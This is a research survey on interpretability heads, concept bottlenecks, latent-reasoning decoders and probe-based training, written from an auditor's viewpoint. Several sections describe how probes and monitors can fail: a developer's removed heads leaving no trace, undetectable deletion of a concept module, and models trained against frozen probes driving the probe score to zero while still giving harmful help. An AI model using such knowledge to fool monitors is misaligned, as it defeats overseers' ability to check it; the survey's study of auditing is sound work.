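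Each cell gives AUCs for two groups of designated words, ranked by frequency. The RECAP model lost almost three quarters of its AUC advantage in the first 250 steps, which is about 16 million tokens, or 3% of the tokens it had been trained on with the heads attached. By step 2,000, about a tenth of the advantage remained. Fine-tuning on unseen text from the original source gave nearly the same final figures, so the change of text did not cause the loss.

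Keeping the heads and applying their loss every tenth step slowed the decline. Dingeto says this schedule retains most of the decodability. That is true for the word eight tokens back, but for word presence the schedule kept only between a third and just over half of the advantage over the control. Dingeto did not measure the schedule's effect on next-token loss. Restoring the content later is slow. In the original training at w = 0.1, the heads' loss on the word eight tokens back was still near chance after 400 steps.

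Each of these fine-tuning results comes from a single run. The learning rate was as high as the peak rate during RECAP training, and a lower rate might erase the content more slowly. Even so, a measurement made while the heads were attached is weak evidence about a model that the developer has since fine-tuned. And if an auditor's newly trained probe finds nothing unusual in a released model, the developer may still have trained it with heads like these and then fine-tuned it without them.

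### Stored but hardly used

Dingeto also tested whether the model used the designated content by patching, which means replacing a hidden state and seeing how the output changes. Behaviour changed by only about 0.003. The paper mentions this figure in one sentence, without a unit or a description of the procedure, so it is weak evidence on its own.

This result fits the others. The heads' loss rewards the layers up to layer 6 for putting the content into the hidden state, but no term in the objective rewards the later layers for using it there. If the later layers had come to depend on the content, the next-token loss would probably have preserved it after the heads were removed, but it faded within a few hundred steps.

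### Concepts on the path to the output

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from the readable content. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes the usual version for images. The model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and the model recomputes the species. Changing a concept changes the species scores unless the final layer gives that concept no weight.

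This guarantees that the output depends on the concept values. It does not guarantee that those values mean only what their names suggest. Extra information in them is known as leakage, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the true concepts, ĉ the model's predicted concepts, and H the remaining uncertainty about the label. Take two equally common species that both have black wings. Knowing that a bird's wings are black leaves ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty about which species it is. Now let the model give "black wings" a score of 0.9 for every bird of the first species and 0.8 for every bird of the second. Both scores correctly mean that the wings are black, but the exact number identifies the species, so no uncertainty remains and the leakage is 0.69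 nats.

Park calls a model of this kind soft, because it passes scores to the final layer. A hard model passes only 0 or 1, so both species would get a 1 and nothing would leak unless the model made mistakes. If it wrongly marked the wings of every bird of the second species as not black, the concept would again identify the species. Makonnen and colleagues therefore describe leakage in hard models as weaker, not absent, though Park reports none in a new model with binary concepts. Hard concepts reduced accuracy only slightly in Park's tests. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, an ordinary hard model identified 38.0% correctly and a soft one 39.3%.

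To estimate leakage on real data, a researcher trains one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then subtracts the second classifier's loss from the first's. The estimate depends on the classifiers used. In tests on synthetic data, Makonnen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates, although true leakage can't be negative.

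### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows how much a model can gain from information outside its concepts. On a set of bird images with only 22 labelled concepts, a model that predicted the species from those concepts alone was right 47.6% of the time. A second model, which also used 500 activations with no assigned meaning, was right 73.3% of the time. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937. A good score on the concepts therefore doesn't show whether a model gets much of its accuracy from other information.

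Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should often want this. A list of concepts rarely covers everything a task needs, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the additional information supplies what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in a part of the representation that a user can change. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term for the model's error in predicting the species when all the concepts have their true values.

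The 73.3% model had this term, and its accuracy rose when users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs each model weighted most heavily for a given species. On average, 4.3 of the leaky model's top five were also in the concept-only model's top five. Two concept-only models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5 of their top five, so the leaky model used the concepts in much the same way as a concept-only model. Without the additional loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

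This is good evidence that concepts can still be useful for correcting a model despite leakage. An auditor would still not know what the other 500 activations contain, and they might carry a misleading cue, such as the background of the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate but treats it as a problem of neural networks in general. That offers an auditor little reassurance, because the concept layer was supposed to reveal such cues.

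### Isolation

An unlabelled part can also weaken the concepts during training. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises apples by their roundness and size, but also has a second part, the residual, that can use anything else in the image. If texture alone is enough to recognise an apple, the residual soon fits the labels and the concept part stops learning.

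When the model adds the two parts' scores and trains them on one shared loss, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. For a picture of an apple, if both parts start at a score of 0, the predicted probability of "apple" is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.5. Once the residual's score reaches 4.6, the probability is 0.99 and the slope is −0.01, so the concept part receives a fiftieth of the correction it received at the start, even though it has learned nothing yet.

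Barbiero and colleagues' isolation condition rules this out. It requires that training the full model and then switching off the residual gives the same result as training without the residual from the start:

remove(train(f)) = train(remove(f))

A developer can meet the condition by training the concept part on its own loss. The residual then trains on the sum of the two scores, with its gradient stopped before it reaches the concept part. If the two parts share any earlier layers, the residual's gradient must also stop before those layers, or it will change the concepts indirectly. A detached probe also meets the condition, but RECAP's heads violate it by design because they are meant to change the backbone.

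Barbiero and colleagues tried several designs in small language models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. Predicting words from the concepts alone gave a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding an unconstrained residual closed most of the gap, but cut the average effect of a concept on the next-token probabilities to about a third. Another model had an isolated residual and was also trained to respond to a changed concept as its concept part would alone. Its concepts had about twice the effect of those in the unconstrained model, and it had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based models. All four predicted the concepts accurately, so concept accuracy again did not reveal the difference in their effects. Since the best model had two constraints, the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from isolation.

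### Concept parts that ship with the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a related design to a language model with 8 billion parameters. They released their recipe in August 2026 and call the model Steerling-8B. They require the variables in an explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output, a property they call nativeness. Between the last layer and the output head, Steerling has a concept module that splits the hidden state h into three parts:

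h̄ = k̂ + û + ε,  where ε = h − k̂ − û

The first part, k̂, adds up one vector for each of about 33,000 named concepts, weighted by how strongly the module detects that concept. The second, û, does the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The output head is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. Anyone with the deployed model can therefore compute how much a named concept added to a given token's score.

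Several training techniques encourage the model to rely on the concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop ε so that the model cannot count on it. They also sometimes replace k̂ with a version built from the correct concept labels (teacher forcing), which makes the next-token loss less likely to push unrelated information into the named concepts. Barbiero and colleagues judge that Steerling's losses encourage isolation but its structure does not guarantee it.

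The concept module makes up about 4% of the parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also report that the concepts supply 87.6% of the total size of the token scores, ignoring signs, and the residual supplies the rest. That figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts added 3 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones 4 and the residual 1, the concepts' share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, but the named concepts would supply only 3/8 of the score.

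Because of how ε is defined, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state h in normal use. A developer could therefore delete the concept module, pass h directly to the output head, and get the same outputs, except when an operator was steering the model with the concepts. Behavioural tests would not detect the deletion, so an auditor would have to check that the deployed files still contain the module.

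## Decoders that supervise hidden reasoning and are then removed

Many language models answer hard questions by first writing out their reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought. Anyone can read that text, though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Writing it is slow because the model runs once for every token. Latent reasoning skips most of this writing. The model feeds its last-layer hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token's embedding. It repeats this a set number of times and then gives its answer in ordinary text.

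*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A model that reasons in writing would produce 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70, while a latent reasoning model produces a few vectors and then the answer, "70".

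Two well-known methods, Coconut and CODI, train these vectors only indirectly, without specifying which vector should hold which step. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them one at a time with hidden states until no written steps remain. CODI trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with latent vectors, and pushes the hidden state just before the answer in the latent version towards its counterpart in the written version.

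### A decoder for every step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, supplied that instruction with an auxiliary component: a decoder that must write out step k of the solution from the k-th vector. Training needs problems with known written steps. For each problem x, the model first builds K latent states:

z_k = H_θ(x, z_1, …, z_(k−1))  for k = 1 to K

H_θ is the last-layer hidden state at the last position. The model then writes its answer a, using the question and all K states. The decoder, which has its own weights φ, receives one state at a time. For Carmen's problem, it has to write "10×3=30" from z_1, "5×8=40" from z_2 and "30+40=70" from z_3. It isn't given the question, so it can get the numbers only from the vector.

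Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = λ_step·L_step + λ_ans·L_ans

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p_φ(y_(k,t) | z_k, y_(k,<t))

L_ans = −Σ_t log p_θ(a_t | x, z_1, …, z_K, a_(<t))

Here y_(k,t) is the t-th token of step k, and the subscript <t means the tokens before it. The gradient of L_step passes through the decoder into z_k and then into the backbone. Because the model computes each state from the ones before it, the decoder's error on the third step also trains the first two states. After training, the developer deletes the decoder, and the model still runs its K latent steps and gives exactly the same answers.

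The decoder has the same architecture as the model it supervises, so a model with a billion parameters needs a decoder with roughly a billion more. The harmfulness head has only 4,097. A decoder this capable can work out the 30 by itself once it has written "10×3=", so a correct decoded step shows that z_1 contained enough information to select the right multiplication, but not that it contained the product.

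CODI alone reached 52.7% accuracy on grade-school maths problems with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Adding a 1-billion-parameter decoder raised this to 56.1%, but using a decoder of 3 or 8 billion parameters instead lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the larger decoders' representations matched the model's less well.

### The collapse it was built to prevent

When Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut, accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of latent steps from one to four. At five steps, training sometimes failed, and accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The latent vectors in a failed run were nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful five-step run. The model's output head decoded them mostly into numbers and no longer into arithmetic operators.

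The step loss penalizes this kind of collapse. If z_1 and z_2 are identical, the decoder has to divide its probability between "10×3=30" and "5×8=40", and it can do no better than giving each a probability of one half. Its total loss on the two steps is then at least 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. The model can get below that only by making the two states different. With the decoder attached, the average distance between states was 32.8.

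Accuracy also improved in every comparison on the same maths benchmark, GSM8k:

| Model | Latent method | Without decoder | Trained with decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
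| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The decoder helped Coconut most. CODI already gets some guidance from the written solution, and its gain on GPT-2 was only 0.6 points, which is within sampling error on a test of 1,319 questions. The paper's introduction gives that gain as 4.3 points, but its results table does not support this figure. The two larger models still scored 8 to 9 points below written reasoning.

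### Reading the states without a decoder

An auditor who has the weights can still run the model and record every latent state. Each one is a last-layer hidden state, so the auditor can read it through the output head, as the logit lens does with middle layers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, using six latent states. None of these models had a step decoder, so the results show how much an auditor may be able to read from states that no one trained to produce text.

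Almost all of Carmen's problem was readable in the Coconut version of GPT-2. At the first position, 3 and 10 were the second and third most likely tokens. At the second, 30 was the most likely. The numbers 5 and 8 appeared at the fourth position, and 40 was the most likely token at the fifth. At the seventh, where the model is about to stop reasoning and answer, the most likely token was 70.

To check thousands of problems in this way, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. It looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens at positions before the 70, then for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. It ignores operators because they rarely appear in the decoded states. A successful search therefore finds the right numbers in a possible order, but it does not show that the model multiplied 10 by 3.

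With this search, they found a complete reference solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. The search could take operands directly from the question, so for Carmen's problem it had to find only 30, 40 and 70 in the states. When every operand also had to appear in the states, the rate was 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and only 8% to 17% for the other three models. The states of most models therefore contained readable intermediate results, but not whole equations.

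Two comparisons suggest that the matches are not accidental. Searches for solutions to unrelated problems of the same length succeeded at most 8% of the time, even with the best of five tries. Reference solutions were also found less often when the model answered wrongly, at 24% to 36%.

An auditor investigating an unfamiliar answer won't have a reference solution. Without one, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess which step a state holds, then test the guess by editing the question. For example, if the edited question says Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, a state that holds 10×3 should change from 30 to 60. They tried three edits for each step, on 460 suitable problems. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, 93% of correct answers had a full chain of steps that each passed at least one test, and 67% had a chain in which every step passed all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage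 points lower, so the method is least informative about the failures, which an auditor would most want to explain.

The test shows that a state changes as expected when the question is edited, which is better evidence than finding the right number there once. It does not show that the answer depends on the state, because the model can also read the edited question directly. Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions, so models that develop latent reasoning without them may be much harder to interpret.

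### When the model does not need its latent states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cut latent reasoning short and forced the models to answer immediately. On two sets of logic puzzles, which ask whether something belongs to a category given a chain of "is a" statements, the models rarely needed any latent states to reach their usual answer. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their written steps.

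This was surprising because latent reasoning had seemed to help on these puzzles. On the harder set, the Coconut version of GPT-2 got 98.0% right, while a version trained to answer directly got 76.0%. But the Coconut model had also learned from worked solutions, which the direct one never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in all three ways: directly, with written reasoning and with latent reasoning. The direct and latent modes scored the same for Coconut and within 0.4 points of each other for CODI, so the advantage had come from the training.

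On maths, cutting the latent steps short changed answers. But in the models trained for all three modes, latent reasoning clearly beat direct answering in only one of four cases, by 5.9 points. In the other three, it ranged from 0.9 points better to 2.4 points worse. An auditor should therefore check whether the model's answer changes without a latent state before interpreting what that state contains.

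### Joint, detached and absent decoders

Wei and colleagues let the decoder's error train the model, so their results do not show whether a detached decoder could provide the same view without changing the model. Elshabrawy, Utiyama and Aji (2026), in *StepJEPA*, compared these options in a different latent reasoning system. During training, StepJEPA encodes each written step as a small block of vectors, z_t. A predictor then forecasts each block from the question and the earlier blocks, and its main loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the encoding:

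L_JEPA = average over steps of ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖²

At run time the model has no written steps and works only from the blocks it forecasts, ẑ_t. A decoder can turn these blocks, or blocks encoded from written steps, back into text. The same transformer encodes, forecasts, decodes and answers, so a developer who releases the model also releases nearly all of the decoder.

The table shows how the decoder's training affected accuracy on GSM8k in three small models.

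| Parameters | Joint decoder | Joint, at 0.3 of the weight | Detached decoder | No decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 26.7% | 22.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| 34 million | 28.7% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| 48 million | 32.2% | 31.5% | 32.2% | 32.0% |

Each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so apart from the 22.8%, the differences within each row are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Removing L_JEPA while keeping the decoder had a much larger effect, lowering the smallest model's score from 26.7% to 18.9%. The small differences within rows are compatible with the gains from SIM-CoT, since L_JEPA already ties each state to a particular step and leaves the decoder little to add. A developer using such a loss could train a detached decoder for inspection with very little loss of accuracy.

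The table compares answers, not decoded text, so it does not show whether the detached decoder would read the states equally well. Elshabrawy and colleagues report that the joint decoder reproduced 97% to 100% of steps exactly, but it was reading encodings of the reference steps. That tests only whether correct text can be converted to vectors and back, whereas an auditor would need to read the model's own forecasts, which may be wrong. They also report a figure of 98.1% to 98.5% alongside the comparison of 19-million-parameter models, but do not clearly state which decoder produced it.

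In one example, a shop sells glasses for $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, and the question asks for the cost of 16. The decoder's text for the model's last forecast gave 24, which matched neither the correct answer, $64, nor the model's answer, 23.

Elshabrawy and colleagues also shuffled the forecasts or set them to zero before the model answered. Accuracy fell to chance or nearly to zero, so the complete model does use the forecasts. But a version trained with the decoder and without L_JEPA still scored 82.3% on a deduction task after shuffling, so, as with RECAP, training the states to be readable did not make the model rely on them.

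### Keeping the decoder as a monitor

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether the text from SIM-CoT's decoder would help someone catch bad reasoning if a developer kept the decoder. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020" to a question, and the hint was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Monitors saw only the run with the hint and had to say whether the model had relied on it.

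Hints reduced the released SIM-CoT model's maths accuracy from 56.1% to 29.5%, which made it a poor test subject. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, and the other models in their comparison, to exploit hints. They then trained a language model to classify various kinds of text, and a probe to classify the hidden states at the answer. The table gives these monitors' approximate AUCs for SIM-CoT, both on the kind of data they were trained on and on new data.

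| What the monitor reads | Maths | New maths set | Common-sense questions | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Text from the decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Text from the output head | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The decoder's text was hardly more useful than the answer alone. On maths, the output head did better, although it wasn't trained for this purpose. It came close to the 0.92 that a monitor reached by reading a different model's written reasoning. The probe was the best monitor in most comparisons across models, but not for SIM-CoT on common-sense questions.

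Written maths reasoning helps a monitor because when a model relies on a hint, its answer often contradicts its written steps. In the model that reasoned in writing, the answer disagreed with the last calculated step in 79% of hint-reliant cases and 4% of the others. A decoder that recovered the real calculation from hidden reasoning could have exposed the same mismatch, but SIM-CoT's decoder produced noisy, repetitive equations. On common-sense questions, it turned every state into a phrase beginning with "People".

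These results come from one 1-billion-parameter base model with a deliberately trained habit. The fine-tuning changed the maths model after Wei and colleagues had trained its decoder, so unless the decoder was refitted, some of its weakness may come from changes in the hidden states it reads. Even so, a developer who offers a saved decoder to an auditor should first show that its text predicts something about the model's behaviour that the answer and the output head do not.

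### Where the answer travels

A step decoder receives only z_k, but the model can also get information about its earlier work from its attention cache. At every position, each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector in this cache. The keys help determine how much later positions attend to each earlier position, and the values contain the information they retrieve. At a latent position, the values can include information that attention has copied from the question, in addition to what came in with z_k.

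Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested which of these vectors carry an answer by moving them between problems. In one example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13. In a second problem, she has 11 red balls left. If vectors moved from the second problem to the first carry the 11, the first problem's answer should change to 11 + 8 = 19. They measured how often the new answer became the most likely of a few fixed candidates.

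In a CODI version of GPT-2, transplanting the latent positions' values from two of the twelve layers changed the answer in 88% to 91% of cases. Transplanting only the keys or only the current hidden state had much weaker effects. Values from the most recent position changed the answer in 20% of cases, compared with at least 98% for values from the last three or more positions. When late-layer values were replaced with ones from a random problem, the original answer remained the top-ranked answer only 21% of the time, so this model also needs its late-layer values.

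Ding and colleagues ran the same tests on their own reproduction of a SIM-CoT model. The two-layer transplant worked in 96% to 99% of cases, but when they corrupted the values, the original answer still ranked first 61% of the time. They consider this effect too weak to show that the model needs the values. This model also relied more on the current hidden state, as one might expect from a loss that trains each state to encode a whole step, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

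The pattern did not hold for other models. In three newly trained CODI models with high accuracy, the two-layer transplant worked at most 14% of the time. In models with 8 billion parameters, transplanting the whole latent part of the cache never changed the answer on the main tasks, while transplanting the question's part almost always did. Transplanting the question's part was enough even before latent reasoning began. A decoder for the latent states of such a model might produce sensible steps while the answer depended on vectors the decoder never read. An auditor would have to repeat the transplants on the model being audited.

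### A correct explanation of a wrong answer

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) have the model decode its own latent states, hoping to bring explanation and computation closer together. They prompt the model to describe the states from an earlier run without showing it the question again. There is no separate decoder to delete, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the recorded states can ask the model for an explanation.

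The decoded steps can be correct even when the model's answer is wrong. In one example, Tom sails from 1 to 4 p.m. at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model had to find how long the return trip takes. The decoded steps were 4−1=3, 3×10=30 and 30/6=5, which correctly solve the problem, but the model answered 2.

Following those steps to the end gives 5, but the model answered 2. It may have used the first two steps and failed at the division, or it may have reached 2 by an unrelated method, and the decoded text doesn't show which. The training objective allows either, because it adds a loss for the answer to a loss for the explanation and has no term that requires the two to agree. The model also has access to the question when it answers, but only to the latent states when it explains.

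Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the decoded reasoning matched the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about images, the average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and 0.25 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the decoded text reflects genuine reasoning. But a decoder that always wrote the correct solution would also produce a gap, because its text would match right answers better than wrong ones, however the model reached them.

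## Training a model to lower a probe's score

The heads and decoders described so far are trained to read hidden states correctly. A developer can also fit a probe to detect something unwanted, such as harmfulness or lying, and then use its score as a penalty, training the backbone until its hidden states score low. The aim is to change what the model computes, because a model trained on a judge's ratings of its text may learn to satisfy the judge without any deeper change. After the developer has deleted the probe, an auditor has to find out whether the model's behaviour improved or only its score did, and whether probes still work on the model.

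### A loss built from the score

A linear probe gives each hidden state a score z(h) = w·h + b, which is positive on the unwanted side of the probe's boundary. This is the harmfulness classifier's total before σ turns it into a probability. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen, trains the model on

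L = L_probe + β·L_KL

L_probe = average over the reply's tokens t of max(0, 1 + z(h_t))

L_KL = Σ_v p_base(v)·log(p_base(v) / p_θ(v)), on answers to harmless requests

L_probe is a hinge loss that falls to zero once a token's score reaches −1, so lowering the score further doesn't reduce the loss. L_KL keeps the trained model close to the starting model by penalizing differences between their next-token probabilities, p_θ and p_base, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

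Suppose a reply has three tokens with scores of 1.5, −0.4 and −2. Their losses are 2.5, 0.6 and 0, which average 1.03. A possible training step lowers the first two scores to 0.5 and −1.2, so the losses become 1.5, 0 and 0, and the average drops to 0.5. The same step also changes a harmless answer, for which the starting model gave "Paris" 90% and "London" 10%, to 80% and 20%. L_KL for that token is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.037. With β = 4, the step lowers the total loss from 1.03 to 0.65, but with β = 16 it raises the total to 1.09. The study used β = 4 for one of its models and β = 16 for the other two.

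L_probe uses no labels, unlike the loss of a head trained to keep content readable, which uses them to separate positive from negative examples. L_probe penalises a high score on every reply, whether or not the reply is harmful, so optimising against a fixed detector can lower the detector's score without fixing the behaviour.

### Toxicity in a small model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two ways of using probes on a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, that had no alignment training. They had the model reply to toxic online comments and labelled the replies with a separate text classifier. They then fitted each probe on the average hidden state at layer 20 for 500 of these replies.

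In the fine-tuning version, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary language-modelling loss. They kept the probe's weights fixed and backpropagated through it into the backbone. A developer might do this so that a model learns the information in unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

In the preference version, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to choose the training data. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and they paired the reply with the lowest probe score, as the preferred one, with the reply with the highest. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

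To see what remained detectable, the researchers measured the AUC of three kinds of probe after training: those used in training, two held-out probes fitted to the original model, and two fresh probes.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training (AUC) | Held-out probes (AUC) | Fresh probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
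| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of the test comments. Preference training lowered this rate, though with only 100 test comments, even a fall from 23% to 14% is less than two standard errors. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the rate to 38%, and the probe penalty prevented little of the increase: with it the rate was 35%, a difference of three replies. In trial runs with other penalty strengths and ways of combining ten probes, the rate ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% with no penalty.

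Wehner and Fritz found it surprising that toxicity stayed easier to detect when probes chose the preference pairs than when the text classifier did. They suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that the probe reads. But in both cases the original model had written the replies beforehand, and the DPO loss compares only the probabilities of those texts, so using a probe to pick the pairs gives the model no more information about its hidden states. The two methods select different pairs, which could matter, but each result comes from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz call their measurements noisy.

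The AUCs show some of that noise. With enough data, a fresh linear probe should roughly match or beat an older one at the same layer. But after the model was trained with the text classifier, the fresh probes did worse, with an AUC of 0.770 against 0.866. Most replies were no longer toxic by then, so the fresh probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from.

Using ten probes did not lower toxicity further, but it improved the held-out AUC in preference training, though not in fine-tuning. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can refit probes afterwards has little need for an ensemble. Their best evidence comes from the fine-tuning run with one probe, where the AUC was 0.942 for the probe used in training and 0.973 for fresh ones. With ten probes, refitting made no difference. They also expect resetting an old probe's alarm threshold to restore much of its accuracy.

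A held-out detector's output never influences training, so an auditor can use it as a separate check. Such a detector can still degrade, and in this experiment the lowest held-out AUC came after training that used no probe at all. The held-out probes were also closely related to the training probes, because Wehner and Fritz fitted them at the same layer, by the same method and to the same classifier's labels. Their weights still pointed in quite different directions. Ten such probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

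### Frozen probes and updated ones

The Zurich and Tübingen study used the probe's score as the only signal for better behaviour. For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer never gave safeguards, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

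The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. At each training step, the model generated replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the probe scored every token of those replies at layer 19, and the loss was then used to update the model. Training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, which used probes at 16 layers. The researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the model's original weights fixed.

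The experiments compared a single linear probe with a group of 16 probes that read the hidden state through a small non-linear layer. The group counts a token as bad if any of the 16 gives it a positive score. The experiments also compared frozen probes with probes that continued to train after every update to the model. For each probe update, the current model reread the original labelled replies to produce new hidden states for training.

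Training against frozen probes reduced L_probe to zero, but the models still behaved harmfully. The researchers measured this with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much useful help a reply gives to a harmful request. On 100 harmful prompts, the score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Training against continuously updated probes lowered the score substantially, while average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to the starting level.

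A low probe score doesn't specify what a good answer would be, and even the improved models did not behave as a developer would probably want. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral.

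The honesty results were better. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear group, and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The replies stayed coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the claim was false. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reported results on the same 100 prompts they used to choose the checkpoint, picking the one with the best MASK score among those that kept 95% of general ability. But that choice can't easily explain a rise from 0.47 to 0.75.

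A developer may find the method attractive simply because it needs less training data. With Mistral and a matched set of training pairs, updated probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability than DPO when data was scarce, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs.

### What a fresh probe can establish

After training with updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on 250 unseen examples of each class. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

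| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With test sets of this size, an AUC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.015, so most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Both properties remained decodable, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents as evidence that training on probes need not undermine later audits.

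Fresh probes did just as well on the models that had stayed harmful. The fresh-probe AUC for Llama was 0.90 whether it had been trained against a single frozen probe or an updated one. Across both models and both types of probe, the AUCs for the frozen and updated versions differed by at most 0.01. An auditor with only these AUCs could not tell which training had reduced harmful behaviour.

A good score on the probe used in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, since the frozen probe's loss reached zero on models that still gave harmful help. A high AUC from a fresh probe is evidence that harmfulness is still decodable. This is useful to an auditor building a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model behaves well.

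A high score from a fresh probe on a single reply doesn't prove that the model misbehaved. In a harmless recipe from the trained Llama model, a fresh probe gave its highest token scores to the word "bomb", although it scored the whole reply as benign.

The test texts limit the result further. The BeaverTails replies came from the dataset, so the harmfulness AUCs in the table describe how the trained model represents harmful text that it reads. They don't show how well a probe would catch harmful text that the model writes. For honesty, the AUC of 0.99 came from examples in which a model had been told to deceive. On MASK, where the researchers measured the actual improvement in honesty, a fresh probe fitted on those examples was already mediocre before training, with an AUC of 0.73. After training, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.72 or 0.69.

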